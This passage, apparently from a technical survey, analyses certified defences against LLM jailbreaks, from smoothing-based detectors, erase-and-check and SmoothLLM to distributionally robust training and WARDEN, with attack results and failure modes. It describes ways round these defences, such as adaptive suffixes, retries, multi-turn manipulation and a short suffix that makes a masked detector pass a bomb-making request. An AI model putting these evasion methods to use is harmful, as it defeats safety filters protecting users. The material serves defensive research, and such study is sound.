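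No method can prove a better bound from p alone, because the packed knapsack describes a function whose average is p on the original prompt and equals the minimum on the attacked one. A better certificate would need more information about the model, and Chen and colleagues suggest also measuring its average on several other texts. This would rule out many of the worst functions but turn the knapsack into a harder linear program.

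### Estimating the average

The 20-token prompt has only 15,504 possible copies, so a developer could run the detector on all of them and compute p exactly. A 200-token prompt with 50 visible tokens has more than 10⁴⁷, so in practice developers draw copies at random and use a lower confidence limit in place of p.

If the detector flags 900 of 1,000 copies, the one-sided 99% lower limit is about 0.876. The guaranteed share after one changed token falls from 0.65 to about 0.63, and the certificate still holds. If the detector flags 18 of 20 copies, the observed share is the same, but the lower limit is about 0.64, so the guaranteed share is 0.39 and there is no certificate.

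A certificate based on sampling holds only with a stated level of confidence. Chen and colleagues use 99% for each prompt separately. Across the 50 prompts of their test, the probability that at least one limit is wrong could be as high as 50%. To be 99% confident in all 50 limits at once, they would need 99.98% confidence in each.

They ran each prompt through the detector a million times, and the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight data-centre GPUs.

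### Early certificates for text classifiers

Researchers first used smoothing on text to protect classifiers from word substitutions. SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces each word with one chosen uniformly at random from a set containing the word and its synonyms. RanMASK, by Zeng and colleagues, masks a fixed share of the words. Chen and colleagues note that SAFER's proof has the same structure as the masking example, in which either only one of the two texts can produce a given copy or both produce it with equal probability.

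*Text-CRS* extended smoothing to other word-level changes by choosing a type of noise for each. Zhang and colleagues shuffled words to cover reordering, deleted embeddings at random to cover deletion and added Gaussian noise to the embeddings to cover insertion. For substitution, they made close synonyms more likely than distant ones because they considered SAFER's equal probabilities unrealistic. They report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% across three datasets and two types of model, including BERT.

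All three methods certify a classifier's label. They suit tasks such as sentiment analysis, where the attacker makes small changes to preserve the text's meaning. A jailbreak suffix, by contrast, can be longer than the request.

### Attacks on randomised and fixed defences

Chen and colleagues attacked jailbreak defences to get upper bounds on their worst-case robustness before computing certificates for them. Their attack, I²-GCG, is a stronger version of GCG that searches for a 20-token suffix using the loss of the whole defended system. They tested it on 50 AdvBench prompts and counted a defence as successful if the reply contained a standard refusal phrase.

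Four of the defences were deterministic: a filter for improbable text, example refusals in the prompt, a reminder to behave safely, and a safety prompt found by optimisation. The researchers tried each on three models. When the attacker optimised the suffix against the defended model, robustness was 0% in 11 of the 12 combinations and 2% in the other. When the attacker optimised it against the undefended model instead, many of the same defences looked excellent. For example, the filter on Vicuna-7B resisted 98% of the I²-GCG suffixes found without it and none of those found with it.

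Randomised defences did far better against the full attack:

| Model | Masking | Token replacement | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 86% | 82% | 62% |
| Llama-2-7B | 88% | 86% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80% | 82% | 64% |

The figures of 62% to 88% are upper bounds, and probably loose ones. The attack changes one suffix token at a time and keeps the candidate with the lowest loss. With a randomised defence, the same candidate gets a different loss on each run, so it is often unclear whether a lower loss reflects a better suffix or chance. Chen and colleagues found that the attack did not converge reliably even within 1,000 steps. Averaging each candidate's loss over many copies would help but would take much more computation. With 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, the attack already makes 256,000 evaluations per prompt, and using 100 copies of each candidate would raise this to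 25.6 million.

Direct evidence also shows that the search misses working suffixes. Adding "do not answer this question" to a request for bomb-making instructions makes the masked detector label the request safe, and this suffix is well within the 20-token limit.

A cruder attack, ICA, places examples of compliance before the request. Vicuna-7B refused 66% of these prompts without a defence, 30% with masking and 16% with token replacement. ICA adds more than a suffix, so its success does not lower the bounds in the table, but the drop in refusals shows that random noise can make a model easier to attack. The refusal count may overstate this effect, because a confused reply to garbled text also lacks a refusal phrase.

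### Certified radii for safety detectors

Chen and colleagues' certificates apply to safety detectors rather than to replies. The researchers made the detectors by prompting a language model to answer "Safe" or "Unsafe". The system adds noise to the prompt, a second model tries to restore the text, and the detector judges the result. The second model can remove the evidence that a prompt is unsafe. In one example, it changed "hack into a corporate network" to "log into a corporate network".

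The noise masks or replaces each token independently with probability β. For masking, all d changed tokens are hidden with probability βᵈ, so the guaranteed output is:

p − (1 − βᵈ)

Since p is at most 1, this cannot exceed βᵈ. With β = 0.1, the guarantee is at most 0.1 after one changed token and 0.01 after two, so a majority vote could never be certified. Chen and colleagues instead set the threshold to 0.000046, so the system counts a prompt as harmful if the detector would flag as few as 46 in a million of its copies.

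The average certified radii, in tokens for the first two kinds of noise and in characters for the third, were:

| Noise | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Token replacement | 2.02 | 1.54 | 1.86 | 1.02 |
| Character replacement | 3.84 | 3.16 | 3.24 | 2.25 |

The main result is a radius of 2.02 tokens for GPT-4o. At this noise level, a radius of 2 requires a detector to flag more than 99% of the noisy copies, so even small models recognised most harmful requests despite the noise. But with masking, no detector can have a radius above 4, because 0.1⁵ is below the threshold.

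The radii depend on the very low threshold. Across six combinations of detector and noise, the average radius with masking was 1.64 at the chosen threshold, 0.89 at a threshold of 0.01 and zero at 0.1.

A low threshold also means the system has to check many copies of each message. If an attacked prompt's smoothed output is exactly at the threshold, each copy has a 0.0046% chance of being flagged, so an operator would need 100,000 copies for a 99% chance of at least one flag. But if the detector flags, on average, one in 100,000 copies of a harmless message, blocking on a single flag would stop that message 63% of the time. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by running 100,000 copies of each prompt in a harmless set and seeing no false alarms. They acknowledge that the false-alarm rate could be different on other prompts.

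The second headline figure is a radius of 6.41 tokens, for a Llama-3-8B detector against suffixes. The researchers kept the first ten tokens of the prompt fixed, added 20 copies of a padding string after the prompt, and applied noise with β = 0.25 to everything after those ten tokens. The radius counts replacements within the noised region, so it does not mean that the detector is safe against any suffix of six tokens. A typical GCG suffix has 20 tokens, about three times the radius.

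The larger radius comes partly from the stronger noise. With β = 0.25, the masking formula allows a radius of up to 7, and the measured average for masking was 6.57. At β = 1 the radius is infinite, because the noise hides everything except the ten fixed tokens. The detector's output then depends on neither what the attacker adds nor the rest of the user's request.

The same limit applies to longer prompts. When the researchers repeated each request five times, the average radius for replacement noise with β = 0.25 rose from 1.06 to 6.62. By their annotation, an attacker would have to replace more than 14 tokens on average to remove the harmful meaning. Most of the gap between 6.62 and 14 comes from the noise, which hides essential and trivial words equally often.

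These certified radii describe a detector's decision, and the robustness figures of 62% to 88% describe a chatbot's replies, so they do not form a single range.

### Erase-and-check

If an attacker has only added tokens, the original request is still in the prompt. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact in a method called erase-and-check. The method erases up to d tokens from the prompt in every permitted way and runs a safety filter on the prompt and on each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system flags the prompt.

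If the attacker adds at most d tokens to a request P, one of the shortened versions is P itself. So if the filter flags P, the system must flag the attacked prompt too. The proof holds however the attacker chose the tokens. The certified accuracy equals the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests, so measuring it requires no adversarial testing. That accuracy was 92% for a filter based on Llama 2 and 100% for a trained DistilBERT classifier, which is a smaller model.

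On its own, the DistilBERT filter flagged every harmful test prompt, but it missed all of them when GCG added a 20-token suffix. Erase-and-check with the same filter is guaranteed to flag all of them with any 20-token suffix, if d is at least 20.

The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 40-token prompt, including the attacker's tokens:

| Attack | Tokens added | Versions to check |
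|---|---|---|
| Suffix | Up to 20 | 21 |
| One block, anywhere | Up to 20 | 611 |
| Separate tokens, anywhere | Up to 6 | About 4.6 million |
| Separate tokens, anywhere | Up to 20 | About 619 billion |

More checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. "How do I kill a process?" is harmless, but erasing the end leaves "How do I kill a", which a filter could flag as harmful. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of shortened versions and its errors were independent, it would block about 2% of harmless prompts with 21 checks and 46% with 611. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts to avoid such errors. It then accepted 98% of harmless prompts in the suffix test, and the Llama 2 filter accepted 97%. With Llama 2, accuracy on harmless prompts fell faster when the added block could be anywhere in the prompt.

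The guarantee does not cover replaced or deleted tokens, because erasing tokens cannot restore the original request. It also covers only requests that the filter already recognises, so an attacker who words a request in a way the filter misses does not need a suffix. The 100% figure comes from 120 AdvBench prompts, and the classifier had trained on other prompts from the same collection.

Chen and colleagues treat erase-and-check as a case of smoothing with random deletions and a threshold so low that one flagged copy is enough to flag the input. Erase-and-check certifies a detector's decision, and with a deterministic filter like DistilBERT it requires no random sampling.

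### SmoothLLM and the fragile suffix

SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and three co-authors published in 2023, is meant to protect the reply itself. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes a fraction of the characters in each, gets a reply to each copy, and has a judge label each reply as a jailbreak or not. It then returns one of the replies whose label matches the majority.

Its guarantee assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever the noise changes at least k characters of the suffix. The chance that the noise changes that many characters is easy to compute, but whether the attack then fails depends on how the model responds.

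Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*. The attack success rate fell as they changed more characters but did not reach zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, one fitted curve was 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, where k is the number of characters changed, so the predicted success rate never falls below about 1.3%.

They replaced the assumption with a "(k, ε)-unstable" one, in which the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once the noise has changed at least k characters of the suffix. A single copy then defeats the attack with probability at least

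α = (1 − ε) × Pr(at least k of the changed characters are in the suffix).

If the noise changes 24 characters of a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character suffix, and k = 8, the probability on the right is 0.863. If ε = 0.05, α is at least 0.82. With ten copies, the majority vote then blocks the attack with probability at least 99.6%.

The arithmetic is sound, but the value of ε comes from attacks the researchers tried. They assume the attacker does not adapt the suffix to the random changes. An attacker who searched for a suffix that still worked after such changes could produce a much higher ε, and the proof does not limit how high.

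Another difficulty is that the definition applies to a single suffix, whereas the measured success rate is an average over many. Suppose that 95% of suffixes never survive eight changed characters and 5% always do. The average ε is 0.05, but the majority vote will usually fail against the suffixes that survive. The defence would then block about 95% of attacks, not 99.6%.

SmoothLLM's result concerns generated text, as labelled by a judge. But it gives the probability that the defence succeeds against suffixes that meet an assumption, not a proof for every suffix in a stated set. Chen and colleagues make no such assumption, but they certify only detectors. Using the same kind of character noise as SmoothLLM, they certified an average radius of two to four replaced characters for changes anywhere in the prompt, and 5.26 in their suffix test.

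### A model trained on masked prompts

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, return to masking. They keep the system prompt and chat template visible, show the model random subsets of the user's tokens, and take a majority vote on whether it refuses or complies. They also train the model on masked prompts to recognise harmful requests from fragments. With 70% of the tokens visible, they report that GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2% and that the average certified radius was 14.6 tokens.

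The certified radius does not follow from the proof. Let ρ be the probability that all the changed tokens are hidden, and let the margin be the difference between the two labels' vote shares. The theorem as printed requires a margin above 1 − 2ρ, but its proof gives a stricter condition, a margin above 2(1 − ρ).

The 20-token example shows that the stricter condition is the right one. When p = 0.9, the margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For two changed tokens, ρ is 0.553, so the flagged share can fall to 0.453 and reverse the vote. The printed condition would wrongly allow a certificate, because it requires only a margin above −0.11. The condition in the proof requires a margin above 0.89, so it would not allow one.

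With 70% of the tokens visible, ρ is 0.3 for a single changed token, so the correct condition requires a margin above 1.4. No margin can exceed 1, so the method cannot certify even one changed token at this setting. Even the printed condition could not give a radius of 14.6, because the researchers used 100,000 random copies and a confidence level of 99.9%, which limits the radius under that condition to 7.

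Cheng and colleagues also call their certificate deterministic. The voting rule has a definite threshold, but the vote shares come from random copies, so the result would hold only with 99.9% confidence. None of this affects the measured attack success rates, which are evidence of an empirical defence.

### Combining token and embedding noise

Masking treats every token replacement the same, whether the new token is a synonym or an unrelated word. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (2026) combines a random choice of tokens with Gaussian noise on their embeddings. Its certificate therefore depends on how many tokens the attacker changed and on how far their embeddings moved.

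Under a fixed-length threat model, the method covers suffixes by padding the prompt with filler tokens that the suffix replaces. The finer measure is likely to help more with substitutions by similar words than with suffixes, because a suffix may use any token. The paper presents the framework as one for generative models.

### Guarantees for replies

Most of these methods certify a label because a detector can use a very low threshold, while a generative model needs a high one. If a fraction β of the tokens is masked, the guaranteed probability of a safe reply after d changed tokens is at most βᵈ. A 99% guarantee after one changed token would therefore require masking at least 99% of the tokens, and the model could then hardly answer the question.

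Chen and colleagues describe the narrower goal of proving that a reply will not begin with "sure", the opening that many automated attacks require. If the probability of "sure" is below one divided by the size of the vocabulary, some other token must be more likely. That threshold is even harder to reach, and an attacker could aim for a different opening word.

A majority vote over replies lowers the requirement to one half. Masking half of the tokens could then in principle protect against one changed token, and masking 71% could protect against two. The model would still have to give useful answers from the remaining tokens.

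| Method | What the result covers | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER, RanMASK and Text-CRS | A classifier's label | The change is within the certified radius |
| Chen and colleagues | A detector's decision | Very low threshold and many copies |
| Erase-and-check | A detector's decision | The filter flags the original request |
| SmoothLLM | A reply, as judged | The attack always fails after k changes |
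| Kumarappan and Mehrotra | A reply, as judged | The attack fails with probability 1 − ε after k changes |
| Cheng and colleagues | A refusal-or-compliance label | Margin above 2(1 − ρ) |

SmoothLLM is also vulnerable to retries because it draws new random copies of the prompt each time. If each attempt has a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker who submits the same prompt 200 times has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Erase-and-check with a deterministic filter makes the same decision every time it receives the same prompt.

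In a conversation, the attacker can also change the prompt between attempts. The value of ε comes from single prompts, so it does not show that every reply has at most a 0.4% chance of being unsafe regardless of the earlier turns. If that limit did hold, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 20 turns would be at most 8%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra cite experiments in which psychological manipulation over several turns raised attack success rates by up to 32 percentage points.

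## Guarantees over nearby data distributions

The certificates in the last two sections each cover altered versions of one prompt. An operator may also want a guarantee for the average over all the prompts a model receives, even if the mix of prompts changes. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the expected loss under the worst data distribution near a reference distribution P:

min over θ of max over Q near P of E_Q[ L(θ, z) ]

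Here z is an input together with its label, and E_Q is the average over inputs drawn from the distribution Q. A proof that the inner maximum is at most B guarantees an average loss of at most B under every distribution in the set.

A guarantee on average loss over distributions near P still allows serious failures on a few inputs. With cross-entropy, an average loss of 0.07 allows one prompt in 1,000 to have a loss of 70, meaning the model assigns the correct label almost no probability. An attacker who finds that prompt can send it repeatedly, and a stream of identical prompts is usually too far from P for the guarantee to cover.

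### Moving the data or reweighting it

A Wasserstein ball limits how far the data move. The developer chooses a function c(z, z₀) that measures the size of the change from z₀ to z. The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the smallest average change that turns data from P into data from Q, and the ball contains every Q within distance ρ of P. If c counts character edits and an attacker changes one character in 3% of messages, the new distribution is within 0.03 of the old one.

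An f-divergence ball limits how much the frequencies of inputs change. The divergence is

D(Q‖P) = E_P[ f(Q(z)/P(z)) ],

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is infinite if Q includes any input that has zero probability under P. A KL ball can therefore make rare inputs common, but it can't add new ones.

The min–max objective from earlier sections is a special case of Wasserstein DRO. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, describe a family of Wasserstein distances indexed by a number p. At p = ∞ only the largest movement counts, so every input has the same limit. At finite p the limit applies to an average over inputs, so the attacker can move some further than others. If the average squared movement over 100 prompts may be at most 0.0025, the attacker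 can move every prompt by 0.05, or one prompt by 0.5 and no others. This attacker is stronger than the p = ∞ attacker at the same radius, so a bound over the finite-p Wasserstein ball is also a bound on the robust risk.

### Charging the attacker for movement

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, made the Wasserstein problem tractable for smooth networks by putting a price γ on movement instead of a limit. Let φ be the highest loss the attacker can reach from z₀ after paying for the movement:

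φ(z₀) = max over z of [ L(θ, z) − γc(z, z₀) ]

Their method relies on a duality result:

max over Q within ρ of E_Q[L] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P[φ(z₀)] }

One direction of the result has a short proof. Let Q be any distribution in the ball, with an optimal transport plan from P to Q. For each pair (z₀, z) in the plan, the definition of φ implies that the loss at z is at most φ(z₀) + γc(z, z₀). Averaging over all pairs gives E_Q[L] ≤ E_P[φ(z₀)] + γρ, so every γ ≥ 0 gives a valid upper bound. The other direction is that the best γ makes the bound exact.

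Suppose all the data sit at z₀ = 1, the loss is z² and the cost of moving to z is ½(z − 1)². At γ = 4, the attacker does best by moving to z = 2, where the loss is 4 and the penalty is 4 × ½ = 2, so φ = 4 − 2 = 2. For ρ = ½, the bound is 4 × ½ + 2 = 4, which equals the loss at z = 2. For ρ = 2, the same γ gives a bound of 4 × 2 + 2 = 10, while the true worst-case loss is 9. For any γ below 2, the attacker can increase the loss minus the penalty without limit, so the bound is infinite.

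The threshold of 2 in this example is the loss's smoothness constant, s, which is the most that its slope can change per unit of movement in the input. The loss can curve upwards by at most s, and subtracting the charge adds downward curvature of at least γ. If γ is above s, the loss minus the charge curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak and gradient ascent will find it. The early convergence theorems for adversarial training had to assume this property (strong concavity), whereas here the charge produces it. However, the developer can no longer set the radius directly. The choice of γ determines how far the attacker moves, and the average cost of those moves is the level of robustness the training achieves.

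Each training step draws an example, climbs to a point whose net loss is within e of the peak, and updates θ using the gradient there. Sinha and colleagues prove that after T steps the average squared gradient of the robust objective is at most

2K²e/(γ − s) + C/√T,

where K limits how fast the parameter gradient changes with the input, and C depends on the noise in training and the starting point. Longer training shrinks the second term but not the first, which comes from the inexact search. Both terms grow as γ approaches s. Like other convergence results, this one does not limit the loss itself.

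The argument excludes ReLU units, so Sinha and colleagues used a smooth alternative, the exponential linear unit. Many current language models also use smooth units, so the smoothness condition is less of an obstacle for them than the other conditions.

### The certificate on population loss

A second theorem in Sinha and colleagues does bound the loss. Given n training examples, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ,

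worst population loss within ρ ≤ γρ + (average of φ over the training examples) + error.

The bound holds simultaneously for all models in the family, all radii and all penalties on the attacker's moves. For a given model, it is tightest at the radius those moves reach under the chosen penalty.

The error has two parts. One is proportional to M√(t/n), where M is the largest possible loss. The other depends on the size of the model family, measured by how many models it takes to represent the whole family to a given accuracy. For a family with d parameters, it grows like √(d/n). With 7 billion parameters and a million examples, √(d/n) is about 84, before multiplying by constants that depend on the loss and the range of the parameters. A bound near 84 would be useless for a classifier, where the loss has to stay below 0.69 to rule out an error. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that these bounds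 may be too large for security-critical applications.

Another version of the guarantee has no error term. For any fixed test set, if each example can be altered at a cost of up to ρ, the average worst-case loss is at most γρ plus the average of φ over the test set. This version covers only altered copies of those examples.

The experiments used small models. For a network with hidden layers of four and two units, tested on synthetic points in the plane, the certificate nearly equalled the worst-case test loss near the achieved radius. The plotted certificates leave out the error term. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, all the training methods reached at least 99% accuracy on unaltered images. The DRO-trained network resisted small PGD perturbations best but did worse than other methods against large ones. The inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the MNIST training examples.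 For the other 2%, the search may have missed the maximum, so the computed average of φ could be too low.

### What happens to the assumptions with text

The duality result also holds for text. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, state it for a very general class of spaces, which includes the space of texts with edit distance. But computing φ requires finding the text with the highest loss after subtracting γ for each edit. The search has no gradient to follow between texts, and if it misses the highest-scoring text, the bound is invalid.

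The rise in error rate can be bounded without any search. If distance is measured in edits, a budget of ρ = 0.02 allows an average of 0.02 edits per text. That can alter at most 2% of texts, so the error rate can rise by at most 2 percentage points, however fragile the model is. Certificates for individual texts can tighten this bound. If every correctly classified text had a certified radius of one edit, each new error would require at least two edits, and the rise would be at most 1 point.

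An attacker would start with the uncertified texts, though. For the AG-News network that Abad Rocamora and colleagues certified with a Lipschitz bound, 36% of items were correctly classified but had no certificate at one edit, so those certificates would not improve on the simple bound for any ρ up to 0.36. Nobody appears to have published a Wasserstein certificate for a language model or a text classifier.

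The transport cost also has to reflect meaning. Sinha and colleagues set an infinite cost on changing a label, so every altered input keeps its original label. If the cost on inputs were edit distance, the ball would include distributions in which edits reverse a text's meaning but leave its label unchanged. Assigning those edits a high cost would require identifying them, which is most of the classifier's own task.

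Representing text as embedding vectors restores the gradient, and a bound that holds for all nearby distributions of vectors also covers the nearby distributions of text. A budget on average movement has an advantage here over a small ball around each prompt, because such a ball often contains no other text. Suppose the nearest other token is 0.5 away and the average squared movement can be at most 0.0025. The attacker can then replace a token in 1% of prompts, whereas a limit of 0.05 on every prompt would allow no replacements.

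The difficulty with embeddings is that slopes can multiply from layer to layer, and no usable value of the smoothness constant s is available for a large language model. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, write that the certificate of Sinha and colleagues is tractable only for small networks whose smoothness can be bounded. For larger networks, the bounds quickly become intractable or too loose to be informative.

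A large s requires a large γ, which shrinks the radius. If the penalty for moving an input is γ times half the squared distance, then the slope of the loss equals γ times the distance moved at the point where the loss minus the penalty peaks. If that slope is 1 and the developer must set γ = 1,000, the attacker moves each input by only 0.001. The developer could use the same γ to certify an average squared movement of 0.0025, equivalent to moving every input by 0.05, but the γρ term in the bound would then be 1.25, which alone exceeds 0.69.

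The theorem also assumes that the loss is bounded. The usual loss for a generative model is minus the log-probability of a reply, which has no upper limit. A judge's verdict of 0 for safe and 1 for harmful is bounded but, like a classifier's error, has no useful gradient.

### Newer statistical guarantees

The more recent theory widens the range of costs but keeps many of these conditions. Earlier guarantees covered costs based on powers of a distance. Birrell and Shen also cover a cost that is zero within a distance δ and then rises, so the attacker can leave the δ-ball if a damaging input lies just outside it. They compare the lowest worst-case loss that any model in the family can achieve on n training examples with the same quantity for the population. The probability that the population value exceeds the training value by 2D + ε or more is at most

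exp(−2ε²n/β²),

where β is the largest possible loss and D measures the size of the model family. With β = 1, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.02, this probability is about 0.03%. D shrinks as n grows, but for a very large family it may remain too big for the result to be useful.

The theorems also show that a model that nearly solves the training problem nearly solves the population problem. To apply this result, a developer would first have to show that training had found such a model, which they cannot do with an inexact inner search. The theorems assume that the loss is bounded and cannot change too fast, and that inputs form a convex set of vectors. Texts do not form a convex set, since the point halfway between two words is not a word.

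*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) warns that guaranteeing robustness to a perturbation of size ε on test data typically requires training against a larger perturbation, because the guarantee must also account for sampling error.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies individual examples under random perturbations, then extends the result to a guarantee over the population. If 900 of 1,000 sampled examples have certificates, the certified share of the population is at least about 85% with 99% confidence. The guarantee does not cover perturbations chosen by an attacker.

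### Certifying a change in frequencies

Limiting frequencies instead of movement avoids the need for a slope. Weber and colleagues use the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no inputs in common:

H² = 1 − Σ √(P(z)Q(z))

Their bound needs only the mean m and variance v of the loss under P, and the largest possible loss M. For every Q within Hellinger distance ρ, if ρ is not too large, the average loss is at most

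m + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²)·√v + ρ²(2 − ρ²)·[M − m − v/(M − m)].

The model can be a black box, and the loss can be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For a classifier with a 5% error rate, the mean loss is m = 0.05 and the variance is v = 0.0475. At ρ = 0.1, the bound on the error rate is 12.9%. A distribution that makes the misclassified inputs about 2.6 times as common has exactly this error rate, so the bound in this example cannot be improved without more information. In practice, m and v are estimated from a sample, and a second version of the bound adds terms for sampling error.

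Weber and colleagues report that the method scales to BERT, and they apply it to language datasets and large image classifiers. Certificates over nearby distributions are therefore feasible for text classifiers of BERT's size, at least for this kind of ball.

Unlike a KL ball, a Hellinger ball allows Q to include some inputs that never occur under P, and at ρ = 0.1 these can make up almost 2% of Q. But if an attacker sends only prompts of a kind absent from P, the distance is 1 and the bound does not apply. The certificate takes the distance as given, so an operator would also have to justify assuming that future traffic stays within 0.1 of past traffic.

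### Groups of examples

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, considered a general divergence ball too pessimistic, since it can lead a model to optimise for implausible distributions. They divided the data into known groups and let Q be any mixture of them. The average loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss. Their method, group DRO, therefore minimises that loss. By the same reasoning, a trained model with at least 75% accuracy in every group has at least 75% accuracy on any mixture of the groups.

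Oren and co-authors applied this idea to language modelling in 2019, with topics as the groups. Researchers have since used DRO to pretrain, fine-tune, prune and align language models. *RobustDebias* (2026) uses it to reduce bias.

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO with BERT on MultiNLI, where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, words such as "never" often occur in contradictions, so a model can learn to rely on them. They divided the examples into six groups by label and by whether such words were present. The smallest group had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

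| Training | Average test accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Without early stopping, group DRO made almost no difference. A large network can fit nearly every training example, which brings even the worst group's training loss close to zero. Group DRO then has almost nothing left to improve, even though the model still does badly on new examples from the small groups. Stopping early kept the network from fitting the data so closely, so the choice of objective mattered. A much stronger penalty on large parameters also worked for two image tasks, but for BERT the results were similar to or worse than those with no penalty.

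### Deriving WARDEN's objective

WARDEN applies a KL ball to the adversarial training of generative models. It adds a layer to CAT, CAPO or MixAT and leaves their attacks unchanged. The base method produces an adversarial loss Lᵢ for each training example, and WARDEN replaces the plain average of these losses with a worst case over reweightings. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues define it as

max over Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ε of { E_Q[L] − κ KL(Q‖P) },

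where P gives every training example equal weight and κ is a small extra penalty that keeps the calculation stable.

As in the Wasserstein case, the derivation replaces the limit ε with a price λ. Write τ = λ + κ. For a fixed λ, the adversary maximises E_Q[L] − τ KL(Q‖P), and the price adds a constant λε. Let Q* be the distribution that weights each example in proportion to exp(Lᵢ/τ). Substituting its definition into the KL divergence gives

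E_Q[L] − τ KL(Q‖P) = τ log E_P[exp(L/τ)] − τ KL(Q‖Q*).

The last term is never positive and is zero only when Q = Q*, so Q* is the adversary's best choice. Minimising over the price gives the training objective:

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + (λ + κ) log E_P[ exp(L/(λ + κ)) ] }

Suppose four examples have losses 1, 1, 1 and 5, with a mean of 2, and λ + κ = 2. Dividing each loss by 2 and exponentiating gives 1.65 for each of the first three examples and 12.18 for the last. The last example therefore gets 12.18/17.13 = 0.71 of the weight in the parameter update, compared with 0.25 in a plain average. Without the λε term, the objective is 2 × log(17.13/4) = 2.91.

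| λ + κ | Weight on the last example | Objective without λε |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 2.02 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 4.31 |

The radius determines which row applies. The weights in the middle row have a KL divergence of 0.47 from equal weighting, so they are allowed only if the radius is at least 0.47. With ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.1, the best λ is about 4.2 and the last example gets a weight of about 0.46.

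Every Q in this ball is a set of weights on the training examples. Suppose a jailbreak absent from the training data would have a loss of 50. Its weight is zero in P, so it must also be zero in Q, and its loss does not affect the objective. Minimising the objective therefore guarantees nothing about that prompt. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting does not guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks. Even for the training prompts, the base method's search is inexact, so the objective may be lower than the true worst case.

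Reweighting can also amplify mistakes in the data. If the example with a loss of 5 is a harmless request mislabelled as harmful, the model gets most of its training signal from that error. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, warn that divergence-based DRO can magnify outliers in this way. They prove a guarantee for Wasserstein DRO, with error proportional to √ε, when an adversary has corrupted a fraction ε of the training data. Their theorem covers linear predictors with convex losses, so it does not extend to language models.

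### WARDEN's results

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues trained two versions of WARDEN. In one, the model learns λ gradually along with its other parameters, and in the other, a solver finds the best λ at every step. They tested the models on 40 HarmBench requests, using four attacks, and on the 40 harmless requests from the CAT study. The figures below compare each base method with its WARDEN version.

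| Model and base method | How WARDEN sets λ | Average ASR | Score on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | Solved | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | Solved | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | Learned | 10.0% → 5.6% | 100% → 95% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | Solved | 10.6% → 6.5% | 97.5% → 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | Learned | 6.3% → 0% | 100% → 65% |
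| Llama-3-8B, CAT | Solved | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | Learned | 3.1% → 1.3% | 90% → 100% |

The best evidence for reweighting is CAPO on Mistral-7B, where the average ASR fell by more than half with little loss of usefulness. The 0% ASR on Llama-3-8B is less impressive, because the model's score on harmless requests fell from 100% to 65%, and its average ASR was only 5% without the defence. The paper discusses this drop in usefulness as its main exception, but the score fell further with CAPO on Zephyr-7B, from 97.5% to 47.5%.

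Differences of a few points could also come from variation between training runs. The publicly released CAT version of Llama-3-8B had an average ASR of 1.25%, compared with 6.25% for the version that Zhang, Birrell and colleagues retrained with public code. That 5-point gap is at least as large as several of WARDEN's improvements. The MixAT comparison is even less controlled, because it compares a newly trained WARDEN model with a released MixAT model.

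In a further test with CAPO on Mistral-7B, the average ASR depended heavily on how λ was set. Solving for λ gave an ASR of 20.6%, learning it from a starting value of 5 gave 36.9%, and fixing it at 5 gave 53.6%, which is worse than CAPO without reweighting. The best radius was around 0.1, and larger values raised the ASR again. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues suggest that aggressive reweighting concentrates training on too few examples. They chose the radius separately for each model and base method, from 0.05 to 0.8, so a developer would probably have to tune it again for a new model.

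## From training prompts to unseen prompts

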